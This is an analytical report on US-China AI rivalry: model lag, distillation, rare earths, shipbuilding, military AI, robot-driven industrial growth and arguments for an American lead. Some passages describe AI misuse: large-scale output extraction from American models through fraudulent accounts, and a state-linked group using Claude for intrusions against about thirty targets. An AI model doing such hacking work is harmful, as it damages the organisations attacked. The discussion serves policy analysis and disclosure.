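A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for the year. How much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leading model can handle tasks 2.2 times as long as a model four months behind it can, 3.8 times as long for a seven-month lag and 4.7 times for eight. METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. A model seven months behind them would manage about seven hours, or one working day.

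The true difference on long tasks may be larger, since Chinese models do worst on them. An earlier Huxiu article, from June, drew on developers' experience and found that Chinese models were close to American ones in short exchanges but tended to lose track of information over hours of coding. Its author expected them to need another one to two years to catch up on such long coding tasks.

### How followers stay close

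It's easier to build something when somebody else has shown it works. OpenAI released the first step-by-step reasoning models in September 2024 and did not explain how it had trained them. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. Chinese researchers also read and write much of the open literature. They produced 41% of the top papers by the AI Index's count, according to Caixin Global.

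Chinese companies developed some of the ideas themselves. The most important mechanism in a language model, attention, compares each piece of text with all the others to decide which ones matter. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a document twice as long needs four times as many. Chinese companies found ways to pick out the most relevant pieces and skip most of the rest. Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum, said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that this reduced the complexity of the calculation by a factor of about ten. Burke thinks the shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to look for such methods, while American companies at first used more compute.

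Anthropic replies that better algorithms can't replace compute, because finding them takes many experiments and a company with more chips can run more of them. American companies can also adopt whatever Chinese companies publish and apply it on far more chips. So efficient methods help China most during the months before its rivals copy them, or where American companies never needed to economize.

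Chinese AI companies are widely considered to have strong researchers, and even Anthropic calls their talent world-class. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded one of these companies, Z.ai, in 2019. Open-weight models help these researchers learn from each other. When one company publishes its model's parameters and describes its design, a rival can study the model, build on it or check its own work against it. Foreign companies benefit too. NPR (2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the popular coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built its latest product on a Moonshot model.

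### What distillation can copy

Distillation originally meant training a small model to imitate a large one's probabilities for every possible next word. Someone who uses Claude or GPT over the internet usually sees only the finished text, but can still use that text as examples to train another model. A company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, then use the grades as rewards in training. American companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission.

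In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, and Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. The White House made a similar accusation in April. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. Their advisory listed the American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably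 knew, the Associated Press (2026) reported. They also claimed that copying had let DeepSeek understate the cost of training an earlier model, which it had put at $5.6 million.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". After the earlier charges, the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Neither reply addressed the accounts or the numbers. The American figures are specific enough to make large-scale copying very likely. They don't show how much the copying helped, because Anthropic can count the questions it received but can't see what the askers did with the answers.

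The copied text probably helped a good deal in post-training and hardly at all in pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 words, which is only a guess, the total was 32 billion words, while a frontier model learns from trillions. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it would be a very large supply of good examples for post-training.

The amount each company copied also doesn't match the quality of its models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot made the strongest Chinese models of the following spring and summer. MiniMax did take the lead among Chinese companies on one index, but not until December. Z.ai wasn't among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February, though it may have copied from other American models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

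Copying seems to work best for abilities that a model displays in ordinary use. Kimi K3 nearly equalled Fable 5 at office work in July, but in a test that month of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this uneven performance. This is plausible, since American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 more on office work. The weakness didn't last, and K3.1 Pro reached the June frontier on UK AISI's simulated networks three months later.

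Stopping distillation would be hard. Chan, the Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, compared finding unauthorized copying among millions of legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". American companies could share information about suspicious accounts, or hide more of a model's reasoning. The surest defence is not to release the best models to the public, but companies would then lose most of the income from them.

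### Would China slow down if America stopped?

If the leading American companies stopped advancing their AI models, Chinese companies would eventually slow down too if they mostly follow American work, but would keep going and take the lead if they could make the same discoveries on their own.

The history of the lag supports the first view. A country with a tenth of the compute and no outside help should fall further behind each year. China has instead stayed around seven months behind since 2023, without ever taking first place on Epoch's index, which is roughly what one would expect if American advances helped it keep up. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese scores even rose faster than American ones from about autumn 2025, despite the Americans' advantages in chips, data and money. The possible reasons scaling01 lists include distillation, that it is easier to follow a known route,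 and the temptation to train for popular tests. But scaling01 also warns that this comparison selected the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, so luck may explain some of the faster rise.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies can make progress on their own. Kimi K3 beat every American model in an Arena contest for designing web pages. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a valuable skill in AI research. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for coding agents in June. A company can't reach first place by imitation alone. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as K3 has, also takes a great deal of engineering, however many answers the company has copied. DeepSeek and others have developed enough new methods that they would surely keep improving without copying.

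Both views could be right about different stages of a pause. For the first four to eight months, Chinese progress might continue at nearly full speed, because companies could still query the existing American models and follow a known route to their level. They would run out of examples only as they neared that level. They would then have to do their own exploring, with fewer chips for experiments, and would probably slow down. Their dependence on American models might therefore limit how far ahead they could get, though it would do little to stop them from catching up. No one has been able to test this, because the best American models have never stopped improving for long.

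The lag could also grow without a pause in AI development. According to Huxiu, Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1%. Rivals can't query a model that its owner uses only in-house, so if the model speeds up research, only its owner benefits, at least until that company releases a successor.

### Cheap models, and who uses them

Most customers don't need the best model. Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The saving varied widely when UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

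These comparisons are between Chinese models and large American ones. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Part of the apparent price advantage of Chinese models therefore comes from comparing them with more expensive American models that can do more.

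The discount on top Chinese models had largely disappeared by December. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 a task on the Artificial Analysis index, while GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower. A low price per token (a piece of a word) doesn't save much if a model uses many tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the index in October, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, and cost $2.11 a task. Chinese companies are working to reduce token use. Xinhua reported that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November, uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor and costs about 60% less per task.

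Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models. Over the year to spring 2026, their models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to Huxiu's June article. Small versions of Alibaba's Qwen are especially popular because they run on an ordinary home computer. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one person may download the same model many times and using ChatGPT doesn't add to the count. ChatGPT was far ahead among consumers worldwide, though in China ByteDance's chatbot Doubao led with 155 million weekly users. According to Anthropic, large companies adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones.

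It is hard to make money from a model that is given away, because any cloud company can sell access to it in competition with its maker. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, though it had doubled every year since 2022. In May, Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from openness and keeping their best models to themselves. Moonshot has so far only delayed publication. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed service in October and published the parameters in November, so it was briefly the only seller.

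If more Chinese companies closed their models, they would earn more from each one but lose much of what they now learn from each other, and foreign developers would have less reason to build on their models. Governments would gain some control, because a company can withdraw a closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has hacking skills that only the best closed models had in June, can no longer be withdrawn.

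## How factories, minerals and AI turn into national power

The United States leads in AI models and the chips that run them, while China leads in most goods made in large factories. Which lead gives a country more power depends on how soon it has to use that power. A better model can help hackers and intelligence analysts within weeks. Shipyards take years to build, but a country needs them to replace ships it loses in a war.

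### Production and a long war

China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing value added, which is the value of what factories make minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. The American share is about 17%, down from 22% in 2004, according to World Bank data reported by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*. CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might* puts China's 2023 total at $4.66 trillion, more than the United States, Japan and Germany combined.

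These shares compare output at market exchange rates. Many goods cost less in China, so the figures probably understate how much it makes. They also average over large differences between industries. China still lags in advanced chips and airliners, and its new C919 airliner depends heavily on foreign parts. Among America's allies, the eurozone has about 15% of world manufacturing and Japan 5%, so together with the United States they make more than China does. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) relays a United Nations forecast that the American share will drop to 11% by 2030. That looks unlikely, because the share would have to shrink by a third in about five years.

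The imbalance is greatest in shipbuilding. In 2024 China built over 53% of the world's commercial ships and the United States built 0.1%, according to CSIS's *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China's Dominance in Shipbuilding?* Funaiole and Hart's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* reports that China's largest state-owned shipbuilder produced more commercial tonnage that year than the whole American industry has since the Second World War. In 2025 Chinese yards completed 56.1% of the world's tonnage and won 69% of new orders, according to Asia News Network's *China retains spot as largest shipbuilder* (2026).

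Many of these yards also build warships. Foreign companies, including some from countries allied with the United States, buy 75% of the ships that such yards produce, so their orders help pay for docks and cranes that the Chinese navy also uses. The Chinese navy had more than 370 vessels at the start of 2025 and the US Navy had about 290, according to PierNext, though the US fleet still has greater total tonnage. In a war of a few weeks, the two navies would fight mostly with the ships they already had, but if the war lasted several years, China could repair and replace its losses much faster. A yard that builds container ships can't quickly switch to building destroyers, which also need radar, weapons and specialist workers, but it can repair hulls and build transports.

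The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and cheap military drones use much the same motors, batteries and cameras. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters in November 2025 that the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, was already making more than a million a year, many of them with Chinese parts.

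Missiles are harder to compare because China doesn't publish its output. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) rates many Chinese missiles as equal in quality to those of the best foreign producers. In a 2023 study for CSIS, *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, Seth Jones warned that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week of war over Taiwan. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimates that the Chinese military spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. This suggests that the two arsenals are converging, though one year of higher spending doesn't make up for decades in which the United States spent far more.

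A long war would therefore favour China, if its factories could keep running. China imports most of its oil, largely by sea, and the American navy could try to cut off the supply. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so a war might end, or become catastrophic, before industrial output could affect the outcome.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

A country can benefit from industrial power without fighting a war. Some of the 17 rare earths are used in magnets for drones, robots, missiles and electric cars. Most rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they occur mixed together and are hard to separate. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

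In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require an export licence for each shipment of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Applicants had to explain who would use the material and for what. Exports were still allowed, but officials took weeks over each application, and few manufacturers held large stocks. In May, Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Elon Musk said the shortage was also affecting Tesla's Optimus robot.

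By then the two countries had raised their tariffs on each other above 100%. They agreed in Geneva in May to lower them for 90 days, then quarrelled over how slowly China was issuing licences. In London in June, China promised to speed up approvals, and the United States lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software and jet-engine parts.

China went much further in October, when it added five more rare earths and some battery materials and technology to its export controls. The new rules also covered goods made abroad for the first time. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of a product's value, and officials would review case by case any request involving advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. The United States had long used the same method, claiming authority over foreign-made chips that depended on American technology.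 Days before China's new rules, it had extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of listed companies.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. China had used one chokepoint to make Washington give up, at least temporarily, part of its control over another. Any American government that wants tighter chip controls now has to consider that Beijing might restrict magnet exports in response.

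Short extensions have since kept the truce in place. The table shows the status of the three main Chinese measures in early December 2026. The dates come from Global Rift, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status |
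|---|---|---|
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Rules of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, some battery materials and technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on exports to the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony and other materials with military uses | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

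Because the April licences never lapsed, China can slow deliveries without announcing anything. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20% less than in July and 13% less than a year earlier. One month's figures could be chance, but American officials complained in September that China was delivering less than it had promised, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Beijing is also making its licensing system more permanent. In August, China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) described closer supervision of the whole supply chain. In July, China restricted exports of goods with military uses to 14 EU companies and organizations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall,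 in response to European sanctions on Chinese firms.

The United States is trying to replace the rare-earth magnets it buys from China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from about 2028. The United States imports roughly 6,100 tonnes a year from China, if August was typical, so the planned output would in theory more than replace those imports. It would not replace the magnets inside imported motors, and dysprosium and terbium are scarcer outside China than the lighter rare earths. Still, China's hold on the magnet supply will probably weaken by around 2030.

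American control over chips should last longer than China's control over magnets, because nobody in China can yet build the machines that print the best chips. But it takes effect more slowly, since an AI company without new chips falls behind over months or years, while a car plant without magnets stops within weeks. China therefore has more leverage in a short confrontation.

### AI in the armed forces

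The US and Chinese militaries both use AI, but public evidence about it is poor because armed forces keep effective systems secret and arms companies advertise products before they work.

Much of what is known about China's military use of AI comes from purchasing records, which are good evidence of what officers wanted but not of what their units can now do. A November 2026 joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee cites documents in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Other documents concern software development, medical records and simulated attacks on practice networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also found that people linked to a military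 cyber-intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The committees don't know what the visitors discussed.

The PLA also wants American chips. Its units repeatedly tried to buy Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to Newtalk's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the annual findings of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The PLA would have had little reason to keep trying if it could do this work equally well on Huawei's chips.

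The Pentagon was not very impressed by the Chinese weapons it examined in 2024. Most drones sold as intelligent still needed a person to fly them or to enter fixed targets beforehand. Drone swarms and robot escorts for fighter jets were mostly still plans. The PLA was still working out how to fight what it calls "intelligentized" war, in which AI would support every part of the force. In May 2026, Anthropic described the PLA as more advanced, using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both accounts may be right, since DeepSeek's best-known models came out after the period the Pentagon studied. But Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

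In February 2024 American officers used Maven, an AI system that searches satellite and drone images for possible targets, to help them choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, a US Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that in exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven could match the output of a targeting team of some 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. An enemy that jams communications or moves its launchers would make targeting harder. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

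These uses save time and staff, and existing models are good enough for many of them. Anthropic predicts a larger change, in which a government whose model reaches a new level in targeting or swarm control could have it in the field "in weeks, not years". An army can install software in weeks, but testing it, connecting it to thousands of weapons and teaching soldiers when to distrust it have usually taken far longer. The drones also have to be manufactured.

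Cyber operations are different because the weapon is software. After Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If only an attacker had had the model, they could have used such bugs before anyone fixed them. Chinese hackers have already used weaker models. The Pentagon reported that by 2024 state-linked groups were using AI to survey networks and trick people into giving them access. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one such group had used Claude against about thirty targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, but the attacks showed that Chinese hackers can use American models.

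A lead of a few months is worth more in hacking than anywhere else in military affairs. The leader can fix its own networks first, and can break into a rival's before the rival catches up. But it has to use those months well, because hospitals, water companies and power stations often take longer than four months to install a security fix.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power over decades rests mostly on wealth, and that wealth depends on how widely people use a technology. He thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter more than a lead in the important new industries of the day, which many historians had used to explain the rise of great powers. In his account, these technologies raise productivity only after spreading through many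 industries, usually over several decades, and the country that gains most is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each trade.

The book's best example is the decades before the First World War. Germany had outstanding scientists and led in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the time. The United States had a large supply of practically trained mechanical engineers, who helped it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another better than Germany did, and it became the leading economy. Japan repeated Germany's experience in the 1980s. It excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy.

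If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead in models matters little. But AI may differ in two ways. First, people can start using a chatbot the day it comes out, without new wiring or machinery, so adoption could take years instead of decades. Second, if AI does a growing share of AI research, the inventor may gain an advantage that users elsewhere can't copy in time. Ding draws on only a handful of historical cases, and none of them includes a technology that improved itself.

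Consumers in both China and the United States have widely adopted AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months before and more than the whole population of the United States. Adoption by companies is harder to compare. The US Census Bureau found in 2025 that about one American business in ten was using AI to produce goods or services, and the share has risen since. Chinese surveys use different questions and cover different firms, so we can't tell from them which country is ahead.

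Beijing is trying harder to steer adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though these targets are vague enough that officials could meet them without raising productivity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the wider effort partly to this policy and partly to the limits on Chinese industry, which push developers to compete in ways other than building the largest models. Even Anthropic, which considers model capability the most important front, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

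China's record with older technologies is mixed evidence of how widely it will use AI. China installs far more industrial robots than any other country but has only about half as many per factory worker as the United States. In earlier work, Ding found that China ranked much lower on measures of spreading technology than on measures of research. The shortage of chips is another handicap, because a country needs compute both to train AI and to run it for millions of workers. But Chinese factories replace their equipment often and make much of it themselves, so AI that works through machines may spread faster there than AI for offices.

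American companies can also adopt Chinese models. The two House committees found them in wide use across the American economy, mostly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. By Ding's reasoning, this makes the United States stronger, since an American factory that saves money by using Qwen becomes more productive. The committees see a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly fair, because a published model keeps running whatever Beijing decides. But the model could contain hidden flaws, and a company that has built its products around it would find it expensive to replace.

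### Robots that build robots

Better models could also change how fast the industrial base grows. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, describe how in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Today, human labour limits how many factories a country can build and run. If robots could do all the physical work, including making more robots and factories, the robot workforce would grow as fast as production.

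Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, AI would give human workers step-by-step instructions. In the second, robots would replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, machines built from individual molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks. The third stage is highly speculative, but the second has some independent support. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what every industry buys from every other, and estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year.

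The doubling time is the time a quantity needs to become twice as large. A stock of robots that starts at S₀ and doubles every T years will, after t years, be

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose country A starts with 8 million robots and doubles its stock every two years, while country B starts with 1 million. The table shows both stocks, in millions, if B doubles its own every year or every 18 months.

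| Year | A, doubling every 2 years | B, doubling every year | B, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 8 | 128 | 256 | 40 |

With yearly doubling, B draws level after six years and then pulls away. With the 18-month doubling time, it needs 18 years. The general formula for the time to draw level is

t = log₂(R) ÷ (1/T_B − 1/T_A)

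where R is the ratio of the starting stocks, here 8. After 18 years each country would have about 4 billion robots, and shortages of metal, land or electricity would surely have slowed both long before. A war or a political crisis in the first five years would find A ahead in either case. If both countries double at the same rate, B never catches up.

So the country that grows faster wins only if it grows much faster for years. Better AI might make American factories grow faster, but Chinese models follow American ones by months, and China could copy much of what worked. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such a state may find it easier to take land, override objections and order companies to reinvest.

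Nothing like this is happening yet. Robot production of all kinds doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. Humanoid production is growing much faster from a tiny base, but the world's supply of precision reducers would cap it at about 500,000 a year, about 30 times output when Epoch made its estimate, until manufacturers built more gear factories. Today's robots also can't do most of the work in those factories. The second stage needs robots as reliable and adaptable as people, and nobody knows when they will exist.

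If such robots did arrive and each country's starting stock doubled every year, an American head start of seven months, about the current lead in AI models, would multiply the American stock by 1.5. If that stock included all of industry, the United States would nearly match China, whose manufacturing output is about 1.6 times as large. If it included only robots, and China had nine times as many, which is its current ratio in new factory robots, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to catch up.

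## The argument that the United States must stay ahead

Americans who oppose a pause mostly rest their case on AI models, where the United States leads, and have less to say about factories. They expect the country with the best AI to become the most powerful in the world. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will be decisive for military and economic power.
2. A country that leads in AI can keep its lead for long enough to use it.
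3. Chinese leadership in AI would be worse for freedom and security than American leadership.
4. The United States must therefore preserve its lead.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. The United States has fallen behind in batteries without losing its security, and it could safely fall behind in AI too if AI were just another important industry. A lead would be worth little if it vanished before anyone could use it. And if the United States and China would use a lead in the same way, people in other countries would have no reason to care which of them had it.

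Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't follow that American companies should develop AI as fast as they can. With an eight-month lead, the United States could delay for three months and still be ahead. It can also protect its lead by slowing China down, which is the purpose of export controls. So people who accept all three premises still disagree about how large a lead the country needs and what it should give up for it.

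### Four versions

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) declares that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it as it won the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

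If the lead is measured by the whole AI ecosystem, which includes data centres, software and customers as well as models, the United States also gets ahead by selling its technology abroad. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Supporters of tight chip controls cite the same race as a reason to sell fewer chips abroad.

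Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more military argument a year earlier in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could do decades of weapons research in a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, he noted, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

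The comparison holds only if armed forces can build and deploy new weapons almost as fast as AI could design them. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to make this possible, but none exist yet. He also expected electricity and construction to limit the largest AI data centres more than chips would, which would have favoured China. So far chips have limited China more than electricity has, while electricity has become more of a problem for the United States.

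Anthropic published its version in May 2026 as a pair of scenarios for 2028. It describes four fronts in the contest: the intelligence of the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and each country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important. Unlike the White House, it warns that calling the contest a "race" can mislead people, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

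In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models in 2028 are 12–24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use the time to secure their networks and write the rules for AI. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China has put them to use faster, its hackers remain a serious threat, and its cheap data centres have spread through poorer countries.

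The second scenario is close to the situation in late 2026, when the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind. Anthropic therefore thinks that keeping the present lead would not be enough. The two scenarios leave out important possibilities, such as a slowdown that both countries agree to, or an American lead that ends with nobody in control of the AI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, the newsletter that Jeffrey Ding founded, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. The criticism seems too harsh about chips, where Anthropic has good evidence, but fairer about the company's assumption that better models bring success on most of the other fronts.

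Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued for a limited slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's September essay as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

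| Version | What the leader would gain | How large a lead | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Military superiority, perhaps even over nuclear forces | Closer to two years than two months | Protect AI companies' secrets, build power plants |
| White House, 2025 | Control of standards, economic and military benefits | "Dominance", with no figure | Cut regulation, build data centres, export American AI |
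| Anthropic, May 2026 | Influence over the rules for AI, better cyber defences | 12–24 months by 2028 | Tighten chip controls, stop distillation, export American AI |
| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Time to make AI safe, protection from military domination | Enough to cover any slowdown | Keep export controls, have democracies slow down together |

### Could the United States win back a lost lead?

Some supporters go further and say that a country that loses its lead may never regain it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* says that "falling behind may mean never catching up." Aschenbrenner feared that being months behind could mean being "permanently left behind". If this is right, even a short pause would be very risky. A simple model shows which assumptions the claim requires.

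Suppose AI capability doubles every T months, and the follower is d months behind on the same path. Capability here could be the length of the tasks that a model can complete. After t months, the leader's capability L and the follower's capability F are

L(t) = 2^(t/T) and F(t) = 2^((t − d)/T)

If capability doubles every T months and the follower stays d months behind, the leader is always 2^(d/T) times as capable. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of eight, that ratio is four. When the leader's model can handle a 40-hour task, the follower's can handle a 10-hour one. A year later the figures are 320 hours and 80. The follower is still eight months behind, even though the difference has grown from 30 hours to 240 and makes it look as if the follower has collapsed.

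With steady growth, a follower will eventually catch up if it moves even slightly faster than the leader. Suppose a twelve-month pause had left the United States four months behind. If it then advanced 25% faster than China, it would gain a quarter of a month every month and draw level after 16 months. That pace seems achievable for a country with about ten times as much compute. China has stayed within about seven months of the United States with far fewer chips, partly by learning from American models. American companies could learn from Chinese models in the same way, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them.

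The picture changes if growth accelerates, as it might if AI did more and more of the work of improving AI. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The leader completes its nth doubling after 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and the follower goes through the same sequence eight months later. From month 8, when the follower starts to accelerate too, the number of doublings between them is

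k = ln((40 − t)/(48 − t)) ÷ ln 0.9

and the leader is 2^k times as capable.

| Months since the leader began to accelerate | Leader's advantage with steady growth | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| 16 | 4 times | 6.6 times |
| 24 | 4 times | 14 times |
| 32 | 4 times | 96 times |

The same eight-month lead becomes far more valuable as the acceleration continues. The formula can't hold for long, because it makes the leader's capability infinite at month 40. A shortage of chips, electricity or solvable problems would slow progress before then, and the follower would reach the same limits eight months after the leader. So even in this case the follower eventually catches up, unless the leader uses its temporary superiority to prevent that, for instance by disabling the follower's data centres. The claim that the follower can never catch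 up therefore depends partly on what the leader would be willing to do.

The leader can also widen the gap by blocking the follower. Suppose the follower moves at a fraction s of the leader's speed. Counting back to the time when the leader had the follower's present ability, the lag after t months is

d + (1 − s) × t

A follower that starts eight months behind and is held to three-quarters of the leader's speed would be 14 months behind after two years. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, the leader would go from being 4 times as capable as the follower to about 11 times.

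The same formula shows roughly how hard Anthropic's goal would be to reach. For China's lag to grow from seven months to 12 in two years, China would have to advance at about 79% of American speed. For the lag to reach 24 months in the same period, it would have to advance at only 29%. The first seems possible if the controls on chips and rented compute work. The second would require Chinese progress to slow drastically while American progress continued as before.

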